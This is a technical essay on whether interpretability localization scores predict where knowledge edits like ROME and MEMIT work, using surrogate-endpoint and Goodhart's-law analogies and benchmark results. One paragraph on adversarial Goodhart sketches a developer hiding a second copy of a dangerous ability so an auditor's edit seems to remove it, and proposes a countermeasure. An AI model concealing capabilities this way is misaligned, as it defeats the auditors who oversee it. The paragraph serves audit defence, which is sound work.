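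$$P(\Delta_T < 0 \mid \Delta_S = s) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_T + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_S}(s - \mu_S)}{\sigma_T\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation matters less than one might expect. With $\rho = 0.9$ and an average benefit of half a standard deviation, a trial with a typical effect on $S$ still has a 13% chance of harming patients. With $\rho = 0.3$ and an average benefit of three standard deviations, the chance is below 0.1%. A site score that correlates well with editing success may therefore still point the wrong way if the sites hardly differ in how well they can be edited.

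A full reversal is the extreme case, but proxies also mislead by exaggerating effects. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials using a surrogate as their main outcome have overestimated treatment benefits by more than 40%.

### Choosing by the proxy

Choosing the site with the highest score can weaken the score's relation to the outcome. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

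*Regressional.* The proxy is the goal plus random noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. Suppose a model has 28 layers whose scores $M$ and editing outcomes $T$ follow a standard normal distribution with correlation $r$. Then

$$T = rM + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of $M$. The highest of 28 independent normal values is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the noise at the chosen layer averages zero, so the expected outcome there is about $2.0r$. With $r = 0.9$, choosing by the score gains 1.8 standard deviations over a random layer. With $r = 0.13$ it gains 0.26.

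Editing at two random layers and keeping the better one gains 0.56 standard deviations on average, more than twice the gain from using the weak score to choose among all 28 layers. Matching the strong score would require trying about 18 random layers. These figures assume that layers are independent, but neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the actual gains are probably smaller for both trial and error and score-based selection.

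*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the noise. If the noise is equally large at every layer, the correction lowers the gain expected from the top-scoring layer but doesn't change which layer ranks first. For a localization score, regressional Goodhart would mean that edits at the top-scoring layer work better than average but less well than the uncorrected score predicts. The random-site control measures the size of the gain.

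The mild result depends on the noise being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, goal plus noise, with other distributions. If the noise follows a power law with thicker tails than the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. A localization score computed as a ratio might have such tails, because a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero, so it is worth computing the correlation separately for the highest-scoring sites.

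In the extremal case, the relation between proxy and goal holds over the ordinary range but breaks at the extremes. Sometimes people have fitted too simple a curve to ordinary cases, and sometimes the process itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can withstand, so its highest readings no longer have the usual relation to storm damage. Similarly, better localization scores might go with better edits across most layers but not for the highest-scoring ones, which may score high because nearly every answer depends on them. To check, researchers can fit the relation on the lower-scoring sites and test whether it predicts outcomes at the highest-scoring ones.

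In the *causal* case, the person who uses the proxy changes the system. Someone might choose a site for windmills from a model of wind speeds, then build so many that the wind drops. Intervening on the measure can also separate it from the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of the length of a chatbot's answers. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a system that selects for length gets long answers that are no better.

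Editing a layer, unlike choosing it by its score, changes the network. After thousands of edits at the chosen layers, the original scores describe an earlier version of the network. Recomputing the scores between batches would show whether the old or the new ones better predict how well the next edits work. People's reactions to a proxy can also weaken its link to the outcome. Buyse and colleagues list treatment changes prompted by the surrogate among the reasons surrogates fail. Similarly, researchers who spend more time tuning their edits at high-scoring sites would get better results there even if the score meant nothing, so every site should get the same amount of tuning time.

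In the *adversarial* case, other people or agents have reasons to exploit the proxy. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred them. A developer who had to prove to an auditor that a dangerous ability was gone could train the model so that the ability seemed to sit in one easily edited layer, while a second copy remained elsewhere. The auditor could guard against this by choosing the localization method and test prompts after receiving the model.

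### Outcomes and scores that barely vary

A proxy can also look worse than it is, because a correlation needs variation on both sides.

If nearly every edit succeeds, the outcome is saturated and leaves almost nothing to predict. Suppose that the underlying quality of an edit correlates with the score at $r$, but researchers record only whether it passes some threshold. If a share $p$ of edits pass, the correlation they observe is

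$$r_{\text{obs}} = r\,\frac{\phi(t)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $\phi(t)$ is the height of the normal curve at the threshold. An underlying correlation of 0.6 shows up as 0.48 when half the edits pass and as 0.16 when 99% do.

Edits to GPT-J hit this kind of ceiling, and a weak correlation there has two possible explanations. The choice of layer may not matter for these edits, in which case nobody needs a score to choose one. Or the test may be too easy, and edits that all pass it would differ in longer conversations or on reworded questions. A harder test, or a tighter limit on how much the edit can change the weights, can distinguish between the two explanations.

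Restricted range is the same problem on the side of the proxy. Universities see it when they compare entrance exam results with later grades. They have grades only for the students they admitted, whose exam results are all fairly high, so the exam seems to predict less than it would among all applicants. If selection shrinks the standard deviation of the proxy to a fraction $u$ of its original size, a correlation of $r$ becomes

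$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.7$ and $u = 0.3$, the correlation falls to 0.28. Researchers who test only the six highest-scoring layers of a 32-layer model could therefore conclude that their score is useless, even if it is good at telling those six from the other 26. Conversely, including many sites where no edit could work will inflate the correlation, though nobody would have chosen those sites.

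When a relation is linear, selecting on the proxy does not change the slope, which is how much the outcome improves per unit of score. Comparing slopes between the narrow and the full range is therefore a good test for restricted range. A low correlation with an unchanged slope suggests that the score still predicts the outcome, but the tested sites had scores that were too similar.

### Change over time and between populations

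Even a carefully validated proxy may stop working when circumstances change, as time to progression did in advanced colorectal cancer. *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* breaks the decline down by type of drug. The correlation with survival effects was 0.99 in trials of chemotherapy alone, but 0.52 in trials that included monoclonal antibodies, a newer type of drug. However, it was still 0.96 in seven trials of two particular antibodies.

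A proxy's failure may not carry over to new populations either. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have applied the CAST result too widely. Almost four fifths of the CAST patients had had their heart attack within the previous 30 days, and over a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. In a later study of patients with an irregular heartbeat and stable coronary disease, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of similar patients on another class of drugs. But doctors had chosen who got which drug, and the study had no placebo group, so it does not show that flecainide is safe for such patients. In another study, patients with obstructed coronary arteries did worse on drugs of flecainide's class than on an alternative.

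A localization score might predict good edits in GPT-J but not in Qwen3, or it might stop predicting them after further training moves the circuit it located. The direct test is to repeat some edits in the new model, at both high-scoring and low-scoring sites.

Researchers who can't measure the outcome in a new setting can still ask how different that setting would have to be for the proxy to mislead them. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, start from one completed study that measured both $S$ and $T$. They estimate the average $T$ for each value of $S$, separately with and without treatment. They then generate many altered versions of these two curves, apply each version to the values of $S$ from the new study, and calculate the share of versions in which the treatment is harmful. They call this share the resilience probability, although a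 high value means the conclusion is not resilient.

The answer depends on how far the altered curves are allowed to differ from the originals, and researchers with only one earlier study have to choose that limit themselves. In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) estimate the limit from the differences between several completed studies. To apply their method to localization, researchers would need scores and edit outcomes from several models before they could draw any conclusions about the next one.

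## How localization scores are computed

Two localization methods can rank the same sites differently and both be correct, because one may identify sites that are sufficient to produce an answer while the other identifies sites that are necessary for it. Anyone using a score to predict edit success therefore needs to know what it measures and how stable it is.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they need three runs:

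1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researchers store its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors, and they repeat the run with ten different draws.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite the state at one token and one layer with its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

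Hase and colleagues express the result as a share of what the noise destroyed:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In their Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a gap of 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.5, a gain of 0.499, its tracing effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 0.54. Dividing by the gap makes effects comparable across facts, even when the model assigns some correct answers a higher probability than others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) uses the same ratio to compare models. The ratio becomes unstable when the noise lowers the probability only slightly.

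Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token raised it most at layer 15 of 48, by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring a single MLP or attention block has no visible effect because each block adds little to the stream, so they restored blocks of the same type in ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, this raised the probability by up to 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention blocks. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

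Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token as the score for the middle layer. Their score for layer 6 measures the effect of restoring layers 4 to 8, whereas the editing method ROME changes only one weight matrix, in layer 6.

A restored state also contains what earlier layers computed, so a layer can score high by passing on their results. Meng and colleagues tested for this by restoring a state while holding the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but they kept it when the researchers held the attention blocks instead. This is good evidence that the answer depends on computation in the middle MLP blocks, but weaker evidence about which weights hold the fact. *Weight Patching* (2026) explicitly distinguishes where information takes effect while the model runs, which activation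 patching shows, from its source in the weights, which requires a different test to find.

### Knockout

To find out whether the model needs a site, researchers start from the undamaged run and disable the site. The score is the probability that the model loses:

$$\text{knockout effect}(c) = p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid s, r;\ a_c \leftarrow a_c')$$

Here $a_c$ is the output of component $c$, and $a_c'$ is its replacement, which can be zero, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on a different prompt.

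*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends, in most cases, replacing a component's output with its output on a second prompt instead of with zero. Zero is not a special value for the network, and setting a component to zero removes everything it contributes, including things unrelated to the fact. A second prompt lets researchers choose what to remove. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", outputs from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, and outputs from the Italian version of the sentence change only the language. A component may matter a great deal in one test and not at all in the other, so a knockout score always depends on what replaces the component's output.

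### Enough for the answer, or needed for it

Restoring a site tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while knocking it out tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give opposite results about whether a site is important.

Suppose that components A and B can each retrieve "France" without the other. In the corrupted run neither works, and restoring just one of them brings back the whole answer. In the clean run both work, so knocking out just one changes nothing because the other still supplies the answer. Suppose instead that the model needs both, perhaps because A identifies the city and B looks up its country. Restoring just one then has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but knocking out either one destroys the answer.

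| | Restore A alone | Restore B alone | Knock out A alone | Knock out B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Real networks contain milder versions of the redundant case. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, attention heads that take over when researchers disable the head that normally performs a task. In one study, the remaining components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so knocking out the original head would have revealed only about 30% of its effect.

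Knocking out A and B together would reveal the redundancy, but a researcher has to think to test that pair. The largest model whose components Li and Subramani counted has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, which form 705,078 pairs.

Restoration can also miss the earlier components when several work in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron brings the answer back, because its clean output already reflects both words. Restoring only the head does not, because the input still has a corrupted word in place of "Peace". Restoration therefore tends to identify points where the information has already been combined, and researchers who use only causal tracing could overlook the components that brought it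 there.

### Gradients as a shortcut

Every knockout takes a separate run of the model, which is slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. It measures how fast the answer's probability changes as a neuron's activation changes, so multiplying it by the activation estimates what setting the neuron to zero would cost:

$$\text{attribution}(c) = a_c \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial a_c}$$

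The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation falls to zero, but the slope often changes. Suppose the probability of "France" is $\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $x$ is the logit of "France" minus that of its only rival. If $x = 6$ and one neuron contributes 5 of that, removing the neuron lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.731, a loss of 0.27. But the curve is almost flat at $x = 6$, so activation times gradient predicts a loss of only 0.012.

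Integrated gradients reduce this error by measuring the slope at several points on the way. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used them to score MLP neurons in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. For a neuron whose normal activation is $\bar w$, the score is

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha \approx \frac{\bar w}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

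where $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value $w$. In the example above, 20 steps give 0.24, close to the true loss. For a single neuron, the exact integral equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, which is the effect of setting that neuron to zero. The score is therefore a knockout score in another form, and it also misses redundant neurons.

A neuron's high score on one prompt could reflect the prompt's grammar or wording rather than the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore scored each fact with about nine differently worded prompts, kept the neurons that reached at least a fifth of the top score on a prompt, and then discarded those that met this threshold on too few prompts. Each fact had an average of 4.13 remaining neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Two facts shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had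 different relations.

The number of neurons per fact is small partly because the last cut-off was adjusted until the average lay between two and five. The neurons' effect is more informative. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed the probability by less than 2% in either direction.

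### Circuits

A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that carries out a task. A standard task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To score the connection from component $u$ to component $v$, researchers change only what $v$ receives from $u$, replacing it with $u$'s output on a counterfactual prompt, such as one with the names swapped. All other components still receive the original output of $u$. Testing every connection this way is expensive, so most people use the gradient version:

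$$\text{score}(u \to v) \approx (z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and counterfactual prompts, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", both taken before the softmax.

Researchers then keep the highest-scoring connections and disable the rest. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure how much of the behaviour survives by the circuit's faithfulness:

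$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, $m(N)$ that of the whole network, and $m(\emptyset)$ that of a network with every component disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone separates the two names as well as the full model does. A circuit can exceed 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

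Other methods score many components jointly by training a mask that switches off parts of the network. The training objective favours masks that preserve the behaviour and leave as few components on as possible. This can uncover combinations of components that single knockouts miss.

### How stable the scores are

A localization score is of little use for prediction if it changes with incidental measurement choices. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied several of these choices. They repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, corrupting the subject either by adding noise or by substituting another subject, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The MLP effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but with substitution the peak was two to five times lower and barely stood out.

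Meng and colleagues found their results robust, but they compared only different kinds of noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that any noise gives the model inputs unlike those it saw in training, which disrupts more than its knowledge of the subject. On the task with two names, the attention heads that copy the answer normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they split it almost evenly between the names, 0.26 and 0.21, and restoring the heads that normally direct them repaired only about half of the damage. When the names were replaced instead, the same restoration repaired all of the damage. This is a good reason to prefer replacement, though noise does not always exaggerate the peak. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

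The choice of metric also matters. Meng and colleagues placed factual recall at the subject's last token. When the subject was replaced with a different one, the last token had 4.33 times the total effect of the subject's middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When the subject was corrupted with noise instead, the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. Probability exaggerates some effects because it is not linear in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. Probability can also hide components that lower the correct answer's probability, because an answer already at 0.03 can't fall much further. Logit difference avoids both problems, but it also improves when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

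Restoring several layers at once makes the peak look sharper. For windows of three, five and ten layers, Zhang and Nanda found peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may work together, in which case the larger figure is correct for the group, but it is not evidence for singling out the middle layer.

The wording of the prompt is another source of variation. The filter that Dai and colleagues applied would have been unnecessary if every paraphrase had picked out the same neurons. Suppose a site's scores on two paraphrases correlate at $\rho$ across sites, and the differences between them are random. A true correlation $r$ between the score and edit success then appears as

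$$r_{\text{obs}} = r\sqrt{\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.42. Averaging the scores over four paraphrases would raise the observed correlation to 0.54. If a study scores one prompt per fact and finds a weak correlation with editing, the result may therefore reflect noise in the score as well as a weak link.

Finally, the result depends on the units researchers score and where in the prompt they look. Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, while Meng and colleagues emphasized the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. These results come from different models and different positions in the prompt. Dai and colleagues examined the blank where the answer goes, while the middle-layer peak is at the subject. The size of the units can also make localized information look spread out, or spread-out information look localized. *The Knowledge Microscope*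 (2025) argues for replacing neurons with features, which are directions that an algorithm learns from the activations.

Different methods sometimes agree. Park and Jo found that activation times gradient and MLP knockout pointed to the same region as causal tracing in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows where a pretrained model stores a given fact, so researchers have planted information in known places and checked whether localization methods find it. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorized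 the sentence. In this test, which they call the INJ benchmark, a method's score is its recall, the share of the trained neurons that it finds.

All five methods tested did far better than chance. The best was Hard Concrete, which learns a mask over many neurons at once. When the planted neurons were 0.1% of the total and each method could name 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of four models. But at least four fifths of the neurons it named were wrong, because it named five times as many as had been planted.

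Their DEL benchmark uses passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training, such as famous quotations and postal addresses. They set the neurons that each method located to zero and measured how much the model forgot of the target passage and of other memorized passages. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete chose cut accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and 14.7 on the others. The drops were 32.3 and 4.9 points with integrated gradients, and 0.2 for both with random neurons.

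The losses fell unevenly on the other passages, and removing the neurons for one address often damaged other addresses. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method was imprecise or the model really uses the same neurons for related passages. They also found that, in GPT-2 XL, removing neurons ranked highly by integrated gradients erased more when the neurons were spread across 47 layers than when the same number came from one layer. The exception was the first layer, where the removal also badly damaged other passages.

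Mueller and colleagues tested circuit discovery in a similar way. They trained a small model to solve the task with two names using a circuit they had chosen, and measured how well each method's scores separated its connections from the rest. On this scale 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing should give on average. For ordinary models, where they did not know the circuit, they built circuits of ten sizes and measured how far their faithfulness was from 1 on average, so that lower is better:

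| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate for connections | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients for connections, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients for connections, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
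| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Integrated gradients that vary the input did best on average across all tasks and models. Exact patching gave the most faithful circuit in GPT-2 Small but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is slow. It also tests one connection at a time, which does not always predict what happens when many are disabled together.

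All these tests compare a score with planted weights, a planted circuit or the effect of switching components off, but none compares it with the success of replacing one answer by another. DEL comes closest, because setting a neuron to zero has the same effect as deleting its output weights, but the benchmark measures only what the model forgets. INJ suggests that a score could locate information correctly without predicting where an edit will work. Chang and colleagues chose the weights at random, and training them was enough to make the model memorize a new sentence. A method that does well on INJ finds where they put the sentence, but they could have put it almost anywhere in the MLP blocks.

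## What counts as a successful edit

If training can store a new sentence almost anywhere in the MLP blocks, an editing method may not need to locate the old fact before writing a new one. The formulas behind ROME and MEMIT, the two best-known methods, support this.

### How ROME and MEMIT change the weights

ROME treats $W$, the output weight matrix of an MLP block, as a key-value store. $W$ projects the block's neuron activations back to the size of the residual stream. The key $k$ is the vector of these activations at the subject's last token, and the value $Wk$ is what the block adds to the stream.

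To edit the fact, Meng and colleagues look for a matrix $\hat W$ that returns a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ of Paris and disturbs everything else as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys already in the memory, and those of $V$ are their values. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

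where $C = KK^\top$, which they estimate from Wikipedia text, records how strongly ordinary keys use each direction. The added matrix has rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

The key is easy to get. They run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random prefixes and average the activations. The value is harder, because nobody knows in advance which vector will make the model say "Italy". They find it by gradient descent. They put a trial vector $z$ in place of the block's output at the subject's last token, let the later layers run, and adjust $z$ to minimize

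$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{z}(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $o_*$ is the new answer, $p$ is the prompt and $x_j$ is a random prefix. The second term keeps the predictions for $p'$, "Paris is a", close to the original ones, so that the model still treats Paris as a city. The weights do not change during this search, and the rank-one formula then writes the result into $W$.

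MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that it has the same objective as ROME, except that MEMIT minimizes the squared error on the new facts where ROME demands an exact match. For one layer, the update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ is the gap between the values we want and the values $W$ now returns, and $C_0$ is a multiple of the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. A larger multiple protects old memories more strongly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), working from the lowest up, with each layer taking an equal share of the remaining gap.

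### A two-by-two example

Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, let the key be $k_* = (1,0)$ and let the new value be $v_* = (0,1)$. Before the edit $Wk_* = (1,0)$, so the gap is $(-1,1)$ and ROME gives

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which used to return itself, now returns $(0, 1.4)$.

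In general, the edit changes the output for any other key $k$ by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with the edited key. It is 0 for $(0,1)$ and 0.6 for $(0.6,0.8)$. If the key for Marseille resembles the key for Paris, part of the edit will also apply to Marseille. At a good edit site, the keys of different subjects are therefore far apart, which causal tracing does not measure.

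The formula also doesn't depend on where the model stored the old fact. $W$ enters the correction only through $Wk_*$, the block's current output for Paris. If that output were zero because the block had never contributed anything to "France", the edited block would still output $v_*$. The method does need a vector at that position that the later layers can turn into "Italy". In the last layer there usually isn't one, since no attention remains to carry information from "Paris" to the end of the prompt. This fits what Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J, where ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last.

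In the same example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT returns $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the edited key because it balances storing the new memory against preserving the old ones. Meng and colleagues suspect that this tradeoff is why ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases better when there were few of them.

### Scores on the test prompts

Most studies use CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled, with paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects for each. Write $p'$ for probabilities after the edit, $o$ for the old answer, $r'$ for a paraphrased relation and $s'$ for a neighbour. The three standard scores are the shares of prompts for which

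$$\begin{aligned}
\text{efficacy:}\quad & p'(o_* \mid s, r) > p'(o \mid s, r)\\
\text{generalization:}\quad & p'(o_* \mid s, r') > p'(o \mid s, r')\\
\text{specificity:}\quad & p'(o \mid s', r) > p'(o_* \mid s', r)
\end{aligned}$$

Each score compares only two answers. If the probability of "Italy" rises from 0.02 to 0.12 while that of "France" falls to 0.10, the edit counts as a full success, although the model will probably output something else. Efficacy is stricter on ZsRE, the other common dataset, where the new answer must be the most probable of all.

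Hase and colleagues use graded versions. Their rewrite score is

$$\frac{p'(o_* \mid s,r) - p(o_* \mid s,r)}{1 - p(o_* \mid s,r)}$$

which is only 0.10 in the example just given. The paraphrase score is the same formula with $r'$ in place of $r$. For neighbours they use

$$1 - \frac{|p'(o_* \mid s',r) - p(o_* \mid s',r)|}{0.5 + |p(o_* \mid s',r) - 0.5|}$$

The neighbour score is 1 when the edit doesn't change the probability the model gives the new answer for a neighbouring subject. The score ignores every other answer, so an edit that made the model place Marseille in Spain could still get a perfect score.

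High efficacy alone does not show that an edit succeeded. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on each new fact, efficacy was 100% but specificity was 10.3%, because the model also gave the new answer for most neighbours. They therefore report the harmonic mean of the three scores, which was 25.5 for fine-tuning and 91.5 for ROME.

A score near 50% on CounterFact can also come from a model that no longer works. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, applied a long series of MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B. Afterwards, the model had 51.0% efficacy and 49.1% specificity on CounterFact, but 1.0% and 0.2% on ZsRE. CounterFact tests which of two answers the model prefers, so a model that ignores its prompt is still right about half the time. Its efficacy and specificity then add up to about 100%, because the specificity test, which uses neighbouring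 subjects, counts the opposite answer as correct.

### Related facts and other languages

An edit that places Paris in Italy should also change the model's answers to related questions. Two 2023 benchmarks test this: RippleEdits covers facts that follow from the edited one, and MQuAKE uses questions that combine the edited fact with others, such as who leads the country that Paris is in.

The key-value picture gives little reason to expect such consequences. The edit acts when the model produces the key for Paris, and a question that starts from the object of the fact produces a different key. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) report that published editors for ordinary left-to-right models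 gain less than three percentage points on reversed questions of this kind. Their own editor, for diffusion models, stores a second association from the object back to the subject. It raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. Both associations went into the same block of early layers, so the gain did not come from choosing a different site.

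It isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This claim fits the edit and would raise a score for consistency with medical biographies, but the edit specified only his field.

Edits don't carry over well between languages either. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, wrote 1,010 facts in Chinese first and then matched them with English versions. They made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT in one language and tested both:

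| Language of the edits | Success in Chinese | Success in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

The 44.4% probably doesn't reflect partial transfer. The score gives credit for each matching token, and another editing method, PMET, scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English whichever language it edited in. An unedited model may score about the same. Hu and colleagues also found that the two sets of edits changed the model's internal vectors in nearly perpendicular directions. Editing other MLP layers made little difference. If no layer gives much transfer, there is little difference between layers for a localization score to predict.

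### Thousands of edits

Anyone who maintains a model will want to edit it repeatedly, so each edit has to keep working after later ones. MEMIT kept 98.9% efficacy and 73.7% specificity in GPT-J after making 10,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch. ROME, which makes its edits one at a time, was already getting worse at 32 edits.

MEMIT has the same problem when it makes edits one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT's specificity declined steadily in GPT-J, although ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 sequential edits, while editing in one batch still worked at 10,000.

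They close this gap with an update that, after every new edit, produces the same matrix as one batch containing all the edits so far. It keeps a running sum of $kk^\top$ over past edits, so it doesn't need to store the keys. They also derive upper bounds on the size of the edited weights. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows logarithmically for methods that protect them, and stays constant for their update.

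*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* describes faster growth. When $C$ is the identity, each ROME-style edit changes the squared size of the matrix by

$$\|W_n\|^2 - \|W_{n-1}\|^2 = \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

In the two-by-two example, the old and new values both have length 1, so the squared size stays at 2. If the search had returned $(0,2)$, the squared size would have risen to 5. In Llama-3 and GPT-J, larger weights led the search to return longer values, which made the weights larger still, and the weights grew roughly exponentially. This feedback would break the linear bound's assumption that the gap between old and new values stays limited. Rescaling every new value to the typical length in the unedited model raised average editing success from 51.9% to 89.3%.

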